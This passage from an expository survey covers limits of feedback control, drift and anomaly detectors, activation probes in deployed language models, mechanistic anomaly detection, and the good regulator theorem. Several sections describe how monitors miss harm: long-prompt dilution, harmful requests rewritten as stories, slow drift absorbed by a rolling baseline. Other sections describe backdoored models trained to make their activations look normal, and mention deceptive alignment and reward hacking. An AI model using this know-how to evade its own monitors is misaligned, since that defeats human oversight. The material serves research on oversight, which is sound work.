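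Xie and Guo prove that once $L$ reaches $3/2 + \sqrt 2$, every feedback law, from every starting point, fails on some $f$ in the class. The failure at $L = 3$ is therefore not peculiar to the nearest-record law. A law that fitted a line through the first two records would cancel $3x + 1$ exactly, but it would fail on some other function in the class.

The proof works like a game against an opponent who has not yet settled on $f$. Suppose the state has just left the visited range and is $\delta_t$ from the nearest record. The limit on steepness allows $f(x_t)$ to lie anywhere within $L\delta_t$ of the response recorded there. After the law sets its correction, the opponent picks the end of this interval that puts the next state farther from the middle of the range. That distance is at least $L\delta_t$.

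The law can do no better than aim at the middle. If $B_t$ is the width of the visited range, then $\delta_t = B_t - B_{t-1}$, and the width grows according to

$$B_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}B_t + L\,(B_t - B_{t-1}) = \left(L + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)B_t - L\,B_{t-1}.$$

This is the recursion from the example, so the width grows forever once $L$ reaches the limit. Afterwards the opponent joins the chosen points with straight lines, which gives a single continuous function, no steeper than $L$, that would have produced all of these responses. If $f$ had been this function from the beginning, the law would have made the same corrections and failed in the same way.

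### Six records are enough

The original law stores every past response. Xie and Guo suggested dividing the states into small intervals and keeping one record for each. Yao shows that the number of records this requires grows without bound as $L$ approaches 2.914. He then gives a scheme that keeps at most six records, plus five auxiliary numbers, and works up to the same limit.

Let $H_t$ be the most that the width of the range has ever grown in one step, and set

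$$R_t = \max\left\{H_t,\; \frac{B_t}{6}\right\}.$$

The scheme deletes a record whenever its two neighbours are at most $2R_t$ apart. If seven records survived, the first and third would be more than $2R_t$ apart, as would the third and fifth, and the fifth and seventh. The seven would then span more than $6R_t$, but the range is at most $6R_t$ wide, so at most six records can survive. Every new state is still within $R_t$ of a remaining record.

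Six coarse records suffice because the limit on $L$ is below 3. When $R_t = B_t/6$, the next state differs from the midpoint by at most $LB_t/6$ plus a constant. For $L < 3$, this difference is less than half the range's width once the range is large, so the state stays inside the range. When $R_t = H_t$, Xie and Guo's original argument applies.

Yao tested the scheme on a simulated voltage converter with 20,000 readings in one second. The scheme kept between 2 and 6 records, while the interval scheme at its finest setting needed 171 to 190. The largest voltage error was comparable to that of two conventional controllers. It is an open question whether five records would be enough.

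For a system with a single state variable, an overseer can match the widest guarantee of any feedback law with almost no memory and no global model.

### More dimensions

This changes when the state has many components that all affect one another. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) studies the same equation with $x_t$, $u_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ as lists of $d$ numbers, and again finds an exact limit, $\Gamma_d$. One law handles every system with $L < \Gamma_d$, but at or above the limit every law fails on some system, even with no disturbance.

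For $d = 1$ the limit is $3/2 + \sqrt 2$, and it never rises as $d$ increases. Its exact value for $d = 2$ is unknown, but it is at least 1.4. For large $d$, Liu proves that the limit exceeds 1 by roughly

$$\frac{\log d}{2d},$$

with an error no larger than a fixed multiple of $(\log\log d)/d$.

Systems with steepness $L$ below 1 stay bounded without feedback. Feedback raises the limit on $L$ to 2.914 in one dimension, but the limit is below 1.141 in 100 dimensions and below 1.01975 in 1,000.

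On a line, a state that turns back must land between earlier states. In many dimensions, the opponent can push each new response in a direction perpendicular to the recent ones, so every new state is far from the recent records wherever the law aims. Liu's bound for 100 dimensions uses an opponent who avoids the directions of the last 49 states and responses while the scale of the motion grows by at least 12% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 258 over 49 steps. By then the older records are too close together, relative to the current state, to be of much use.

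A large number of variables is not enough to cause this. Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, consider a network in which every node has the same unknown $f$, acting on that node's own state, and nodes influence each other through links of known strength. The limit is then

$$L < \frac{3/2 + \sqrt 2}{\|A\|_\infty},$$

where $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest total strength of the links into any one node. The number of nodes does not appear. If the links into each node add up to 1, the limit is 2.914 for ten nodes or ten thousand, and if they add up to 2 it is 1.457.

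The controllers in this result see the states and corrections of the entire network. For controllers that see only their neighbours, Li and Shi prove a guaranteed minimum rather than the full limit. They recover the full limit by also giving every node the network's highest and lowest states.

### Help from a partial model

The constant $L$ applies only to behaviour that the overseer cannot predict. Suppose the true function is $5x + 1$, which is too steep for the nearest-record law. If the engineer has a rough model, $3x$, the overseer can include $-3x_t$ in every correction. The remaining unknown part is $2x + 1$, and the law brought the system with that function to rest in the example above.

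The model can be quite poor. Any slope between 2.09 and 7.91 would bring the unknown part below the limit. An error that stays within fixed bounds adds nothing to $L$, however large the bounds are. But a bad enough model does harm. For example, a slope of −3 would leave an unknown part with a steepness of 8.

In 1,000 dimensions, the behaviour that the model fails to predict must have a steepness below 1.02. This limit is much harder to meet, especially if the model's errors grow with dimension. More frequent readings help because most systems change little over a short interval, so the overseer can use "no change" as a nominal model and cancel that part of the behaviour. Halving the interval roughly halves the steepness of what remains, provided the corrections can be as strong as necessary.

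Knowing the form of $f$ can help as much as knowing its approximate values. If the overseer can work out $f(-x)$ from $f(x)$, each record gives the value of $f$ at two points. The target in Xie and Guo's law is then zero, and the largest distance from zero, $M_t$, follows $M_{t+1} = L\,(M_t - M_{t-1})$ in the worst case. These distances cannot keep growing when $L^2 < 4L$, so the limit on $L$ rises from 2.914 to 4.

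Functions that grow faster than any straight line have no finite $L$, but feedback can handle some of them if the overseer knows their shape. For $f(x) = a\,x^b$ with $b$ known and $a$ unknown, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* (Guo) gives a limit of $b = 4$. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) shows that the limit drops to $3\sqrt 3/2$, about 2.6, when $b$ is known only to lie in some interval, however short.

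The result implies that one law works if the overseer knows only that $b$ is 2.99, 3 or 3.01, but no law works if $b$ can be any number from 2.99 to 3.01. At any one state, a slightly larger coefficient has the same effect as a slightly larger exponent, and the two can be told apart only once the state has grown. An interval of exponents allows infinitely many such confusions, so the width of the range matters less here than whether it contains finitely many possible values or a continuum.

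Linearity may be the most useful thing to know about the system. Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde (2026), in *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback*, consider $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$ from a known closed and bounded set. If each system in the set can be stabilized on its own, a single control law stabilizes all of them, in any number of dimensions and with no limit on steepness.

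Their control law has a finite list of candidate controllers, each with a prediction of how much a weighted measure of the state's size should shrink per step. The law uses one candidate until the measure shrinks by less than predicted, then tries the next. This works even when the overseer does not know which way a correction pushes, because the set of possible systems can include ones that respond to the same correction in opposite directions. However, the model has no disturbances, and trying a wrong candidate can make things worse for a while.

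### Bounded is not harmless

All these guarantees ensure only that the state stays finite, so a system that climbs to 900 billion before turning back still satisfies them. The eventual bound depends on $f$, the starting point and the disturbances, so an overseer who doesn't know these cannot calculate it in advance. Such a guarantee is of little use for a tank that must stay above 50 °C or an AI agent that must never delete the only copy of a file.

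The overseer in these theorems is also unusually powerful. In the basic problem, it measures the whole state exactly and can push every component in any direction by any amount. Xie and Guo chose this setting so that the limit would come from uncertainty rather than weak controls. The impossibility carries over to any broader class of systems that includes theirs, but the guarantee does not. An overseer that can only block an AI agent's actions or shut the agent down has much less control than the theorems assume.

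The unknown $f$ must also stay the same, because old records are useful only if the system would still respond the same way. An AI system that keeps learning may come to respond differently.

The limit falls, too, if the next state depends on several past states. Guo reports that when it depends on the last $p$ states, no law works for the whole class once $L$ is large enough that

$$L + \frac12 \ge \left(1 + \frac1p\right)(pL)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

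This gives 2.914 again for $p = 1$ and about 1.8 for $p = 2$. Guo left open whether feedback always succeeds below these values when $p > 1$.

In the basic problem, the overseer sees every state before the system moves on. Guo also considers a system that runs continuously while the overseer reads its state and updates the correction only every $h$ hours. $L$ limits how fast the system can drift for a given deviation. A suitable law exists if $Lh$ is below $\log 4$, about 1.39, and none exists if $Lh$ is above 7.53. If deviations can grow by 10% of their size per hour, a reading every 13 hours is enough, but with 76 hours between readings every law fails on some system in the class.

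## Anomaly and drift detectors for machine-learning systems

The guarantees for local correction assume that the overseer can measure the system's state. For a machine-learning system, someone first has to decide what to measure, because no ready-made instrument measures how far a language model has strayed. Engineers therefore build detectors, which compute a score from a model's inputs, outputs or *activations* (the numbers the model computes internally) and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A detector doesn't need to forecast what the system will do next.

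### How a score becomes an alarm

The simplest scores measure distance from normal examples. Describe each input by a list of numbers $x$, and let $\mu$ be the average of the normal examples and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose a monitor on a hot-water tank tracks the heater's power and how fast the water warms, each in standard deviations from its average, and the two normally have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 above average, the Mahalanobis distance from the average is 1.5. If the power is 1.5 above and the warming 1.5 below, as would happen with a cracked pipe, the distance is 6.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

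A *density score* estimates how probable an input is under a model of the normal data. If that model is a single bell curve, the score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

*Uncertainty scores* come from the model's own confidence. An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of such confidence.

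*Calibration* means a model's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, for example. *Discrimination* means its confidence is higher on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails. A model that reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which tasks to check.

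An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations $h$. In the simplest, linear version it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Engineers usually fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A probe of this kind therefore recognises harm that resembles its training examples, whereas distance, density and uncertainty scores need no examples of harm.

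An engineer can set the threshold by scoring a set of normal examples and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. The *false-alarm rate*, or how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, will then be about 1% as long as normal inputs stay the same. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

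### One true alarm in a thousand

Suppose one in every 100,000 actions by an AI system is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of ten million actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of actions is harmful, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the fraction of alarms that are real is

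$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to one in 1,001. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

The usual remedy is to check every alarm a second time. If the second check also catches 95% of harmful actions with 1% false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, one in 12 of the remaining alarms is real. If it instead confirms half of the first detector's false alarms, only one in 555 is real. The two checks therefore need to make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on attempts to extract weapons information from Anthropic's Claude models. Scores from a probe and a separate language model agreed less than scores from two language models, and combining the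 probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

### Drift below the threshold

A detector that judges each action separately can miss a small, lasting change. Suppose a monitor scores every task a coding agent completes, and normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 4 gives one false alarm in about 31,600 tasks. If an update raises the average score to 1, the detector takes 741 tasks on average to raise an alarm.

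The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s, adds up small deviations:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest score. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero while scores are normal. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8.5$, false alarms are about as rare as with the single threshold. After the average score rises to 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 per task and passes 8.5 after about 17 tasks. This *detection delay*, the time between the start of a deviation and the alarm, depends on the size of the shift:

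| Shift in the average score | Single threshold of 4 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 31,600 tasks | 31,500 tasks |
| 0.25 | 11,300 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 4,300 | 93 |
| 1 | 741 | 17 |
| 2 | 44 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

A test that accumulates evidence helps most with small shifts but detects large ones slightly more slowly than a test that doesn't, so an overseer has reason to run both. Neither test helps when a single action does irreversible damage.

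Gradual drift takes longer to detect. If the average rises by 0.01 per task, the cumulative sum raises an alarm after roughly 90 tasks and the single threshold after roughly 190.

Both tests need a fixed baseline. If the monitor recalculates "normal" from the last 100 tasks, and the agent's average score rises by 0.001 standard deviations per task, the average will have risen by five standard deviations after 5,000 tasks but will still be only about 0.05 above the monitor's baseline.

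### Monitoring without labels

Setting the cumulative-sum thresholds above requires knowing how normal scores vary, whereas a *conformal test martingale* needs only the ranks of the scores. For each new task, the monitor computes $p$, the fraction of scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, so that every order of the tasks is equally likely, $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

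The monitor then bets against this assumption. It starts with a capital of 1 and after every task multiplies it by, for example,

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

An unusually high score with $p = 0.01$ multiplies the capital by 5, and the lowest score so far halves it. Without drift, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitor runs.

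Each bet is fair but usually loses, so without drift the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per task. After a few hundred normal tasks, almost nothing is left to bet with. The monitor can restore the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the guarantee that covers all time, but a threshold of 31,500 still ensures an average of at least 31,500 tasks between false alarms. With thousands of normal tasks on record, the restarted test detects a shift of 1 after about 25 tasks, compared with 17 for the cumulative sum. The drifted scores also enter the record, so if the test does not raise an alarm soon, it may start treating them as normal.

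Neither test requires anyone to label tasks as successes or failures, so both also react to harmless changes. If the agent's users switch to another programming language, the scores may shift without any loss of quality.

A model's confidence can help an overseer look specifically for harmful shifts. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its success rate, so a fall in average confidence from 90% to 80% suggests that the failure rate has doubled. This estimate can be off by at most the calibration error on the *new* tasks, which nobody can measure without labels. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and singled out predictability, which includes calibration, as needing urgent work.

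Some harmful shifts cannot be detected from unlabelled data. For example, a new version of a software library might make a familiar command delete files. The agent receives the same requests and issues the same commands as before, so a monitor that uses only requests and commands will raise alarms exactly as often as before. Detecting the change requires someone to check outcomes. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen tasks a week and raises an alarm when three or more have failed, a 1% failure rate causes a false alarm about once in 72 weeks. A rise to 5% takes about two weeks to detect.

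Little research addresses change over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. They assigned 105 to behavioural evaluation and only 14 to the study of whether evidence about a system remains valid over time.

### Unusual does not mean unsafe

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most popular methods cannot do this reliably. A distance score measures how unusual an input's activations are, and an uncertainty score measures how uncertain the model's classification is among its known classes. An input from a new source may have ordinary activations and a confident classification, so both scores can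 miss it.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had learned only the features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs look much like cats in those features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The problem also affects larger classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them, setting thresholds on the uncertainty scores so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, over 92% of examples from two other datasets passed. One of those datasets covers the same task as the training data, so accepting its examples may have been harmless.

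The opposite error is a false alarm on an ordinary input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers' predictions for these photographs are uncertain, and uncertainty scores separated the photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A more accurate model of normal data does not necessarily detect anomalies better. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which normal and abnormal inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. An exact density model of the normal inputs gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score and achieves an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, which places the normal inputs far to the left, gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores and achieves 0.92. If the abnormal inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would do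 much worse than guessing, and the normal data contain no information about which case applies.

A detector trained only on normal examples must rely on some assumption about where abnormal inputs lie, because they could fall among any set of inputs it accepts. Even a detector given both the normal and abnormal distributions cannot separate them where they overlap. For the two bell curves, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 68 percentage points.

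Li and colleagues measured this overlap for real classifiers by training a detector on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a deployed monitor could not do. Even with the largest model, which was pretrained on internet images, the detector's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard test set.

They also tried several common remedies:

- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection on most benchmarks, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
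- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things like the examples in it. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Estimating how unsure the model is about its own parameters became *less* useful as the training data grew, because the model became surer of its parameters without learning anything about unfamiliar classes.

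Defenders of these detectors can reply that an alarm is meant to prompt a closer look. Safety tests on familiar inputs are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, so novelty is worth investigating even if most of it is harmless. This is a good answer to the problem of false alarms, provided that novelty is rare or review takes little effort. It does not help in the dog example, because a failure that looks familiar never reaches a reviewer.

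### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even when the outputs look fine. Similarly, a thermometer meant to measure a tank's temperature might show a normal 60 °C only because somebody has put it in a cup of warm water. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022. The overseer would need to notice that the model's reasoning differs from the reasoning behind trusted outputs, but would not need to understand it.

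Researchers test the idea on models with a planted fault. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". The detector learned what is normal from easy "Alice" questions, then used Mahalanobis distance to try to distinguish hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" questions.

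In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors worked partly by recognising the names. They replaced the two names with 32, and detection got worse on most tasks. They then tried many kinds of detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task reached an AUROC between 0.98 and 1. On questions about city populations, the best reached 0.99 with Mistral but only 0.58 with Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

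No detector worked across all models and tasks. The activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail together, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them, so running several of them adds little. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of examining its activations. After each change, they record how well the model still predicts its original output and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the output relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the two measurements rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that something else produced the output.

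They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. One model insulted users whose biography identified them as software engineers. The new method detected the triggered outputs with an AUROC of 0.98, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Another model had been trained to make its triggered and normal activations look alike. On that model, the new method scored 1.00 and the others between 0.37 and 0.91.

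These results are impressive, but they come from planted faults in fairly small models. The method also takes much more compute than reading activations, and it needs examples on which the overseer trusts both the model's answers and its internal reasons for them. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute.

The theory has advanced less. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers still lack a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, reports that nobody has turned the original hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He thinks a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. But ARC has put the idea "mostly on the back burner" while it studies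 why models perform well.

### Probes in deployed language models

Activation probes have advanced much further in practice, mostly because they use activations the model has already computed and so add very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a monitor would take about 8 billion. In earlier tests by Anthropic, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

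In 2024, Anthropic built a probe from a single pair of exchanges, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the two sets of activations separated a planted tendency to write insecure code from normal behaviour almost perfectly. It remained unclear whether this would work for deception that arises naturally. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, based on common misconceptions, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

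Probes can fail badly when inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of them, because a short request hardly changes the average over so many tokens.

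Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, 900,000 harmless tokens would cause at least one 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The version Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

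The selected probe still missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe and sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

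Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar two-stage system on real Claude traffic for a month without letting it refuse any queries. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to a language model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier classifier, which checked every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts to break the system, attackers found one serious weakness. At the 0.05% refusal rate, if one query in 100,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in 50 would be justified.

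*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reports a probe that outperforms language models at finding harm within long agent sessions. The probe carries memory from token to token and was trained on over a million labelled passages. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

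The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On isolated requests, language models did better at low false-alarm rates. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged whole sessions rather than every token.

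Alarms also have to come in time. In 66% of the harmful conversations, the probe's first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage. In 28% it came later, and in 6% there was no alarm. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the monitored model. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the response are counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

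Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the same processors as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Part of that slowdown occurs because users receive each token only after the probe has scored it.

*Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live traffic, lets operators use probes that can stop a response or probes that only observe it. If a probe can stop a response, the operator must also decide whether users get the unchecked response or nothing when the probe fails or takes too long.

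## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

A thermometer rule, a disturbance observer and an activation probe all seem to work without a model of the whole system. But a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, suggests that each of them must contain one if it works well. If so, every good local overseer would have a hidden world model, and the two strategies would differ little.

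The good regulator theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which concluded that making a model is necessary rather than optional. People still take the title at face value. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, fully accepts that regulation needs internal models, though it denies that the theorem shows anything about experience.

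### What the 1970 theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system is in a random state $S$, the regulator picks a response $R$ depending on $S$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

Suppose the regulator sometimes brings about outcome $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$ in the same state. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator gets the same outcome every time it meets that state. It might still alternate between two responses that lead to that outcome, but this would be needless complexity. If it instead uses one response for each state, the response is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, and this function is the "model".

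For the hot-water tank, $h$ could be a list that pairs a cracked pipe with 4 kilowatts of heating and intact pipes with none. But a rule that always drains the tank also counts as a good regulator. The tank ends up empty whatever the weather and the tenants do, so the entropy of the outcome is zero, and $h$ gives the same response in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*. They argue that the theorem shows the regulator's policy is deterministic, and that a deterministic policy can be constant.

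Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. In his 2021 blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

Wentworth also describes a condition under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator has to compress its observations into a limited memory before it learns which task it will face. It can store the right response and discard the rest if only one task is possible, but with enough different tasks, it has to store the probabilities of the system's possible states.

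### A copy of the disturbance

Control theory has a more precise result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. It concerns perfectly rejecting a whole class of signals, such as all constants or all waves of one frequency. As *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) puts it, exact regulation of an uncertain plant requires the controller to include an internal model of those signals.

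The tank shows why. Let $\ell$ be the heat loss in kilowatts, $e$ the number of degrees below 60 °C, and $C(s)$ the controller, so that the heater delivers $u = C(s)\,e$. With $s$ standing for differentiation, as before, the tank's equation gives

$$e = \frac{2}{s + 2\,C(s)}\;\ell.$$

For a constant loss we can set $s = 0$, and the error settles at $\ell / C(0)$. The rule that adds 1 kilowatt per degree has $C = 1$, which is why a 4-kilowatt leak left the water at 56 °C. The error disappears only if $C$ is infinite at $s = 0$, which requires a term proportional to $1/s$, called *integral action*. This term adds up past errors and supplies heat in proportion to the sum. When the error reaches zero, the sum stops changing, and the heater keeps delivering 4 kilowatts.

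Without an error to respond to, the controller has to produce the cancelling signal itself. An integrator with no input holds its value, so it can produce only a constant signal. The extended state observer contains the same small model, an integrator.

With $C = 1 + 1/s$, a leak that grows by 1 kilowatt every hour leaves a permanent error of 1 °C. If the tenants' demand rises and falls by 2 kilowatts around its average once a day, the temperature swings by 0.52 °C either way. To remove the swing entirely, the controller must contain an oscillator with a period of exactly 24 hours, such as an extra term $s/(s^2+\omega^2)$, where $\omega$ is the frequency of the demand. If the oscillator runs 1% too fast, a swing of about 0.01 °C remains.

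So the principle requires an exact copy only for exact rejection, and a rough copy already achieves most of the rejection. Sepulchre and colleagues consider exact copies unrealistic for signals other than constants, because real signals rarely have a fixed frequency to copy. They also warn that letting the controller learn the frequency tends to make it less robust. If there are several controlled quantities, the requirement applies to each. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves for a broad class of linear systems that a stabilising controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it has a copy for every output.

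This model is still very limited. A 24-hour oscillator contains nothing about tenants, pipes or the effect of opening a valve. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that once regulation is perfect, the controller effectively runs on its own, in step with the disturbance, and it no longer gains any information from its observations. They also find one assumption in the abstract version of the principle hard to motivate.

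For nonlinear systems, the principle needs further assumptions about the plant. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) avoids them by changing the definitions. A regulator is good if it makes the system's output easier to compress, and it contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the system. Ruffini argues that the more a regulator improves compression, the more likely it is to share information with the system. But the shared information can be about anything, and nobody can compute the length of a shortest description exactly.

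### A model that may be trivial

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, with a weaker idea of what it is to have a model. Let $x$ be the regulator's internal state and $y$ the state of its environment. An observer decides which pairs $(x, y)$ are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is some non-empty set $\mathcal{R}$ of acceptable pairs that the regulator and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret a regulator in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states

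$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in \mathcal{R}\,\}.$$

After each action and sensor reading, some environment states are no longer possible, and the others change according to the environment's dynamics. Virgo and colleagues show that the regulator's next belief always includes every state that is still possible. The regulator therefore updates its beliefs as a careful reasoner would, except that it may forget information.

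A thermostat can have two internal states, "on" and "off". In the "off" state, we could interpret it as believing that the water is at 60 °C or slightly above, and that the tenants and pipes will never draw more than the heater's 6 kilowatts. Only the belief about temperature changes when the thermostat switches. The belief about the tenants and pipes is really a condition for the thermostat to work, and the morning showers violate it.

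Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" that the door is where it should be can never change. A detective is at the other extreme, with an internal state that changes with every clue. Both count as having a model, but only the detective's reflects knowledge gained from evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. The theorem does not change the thermometer rule, which is still a local method that works under certain conditions.

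### What many goals require

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals. In their theorem, a goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, stay fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent does not act randomly. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$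 with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

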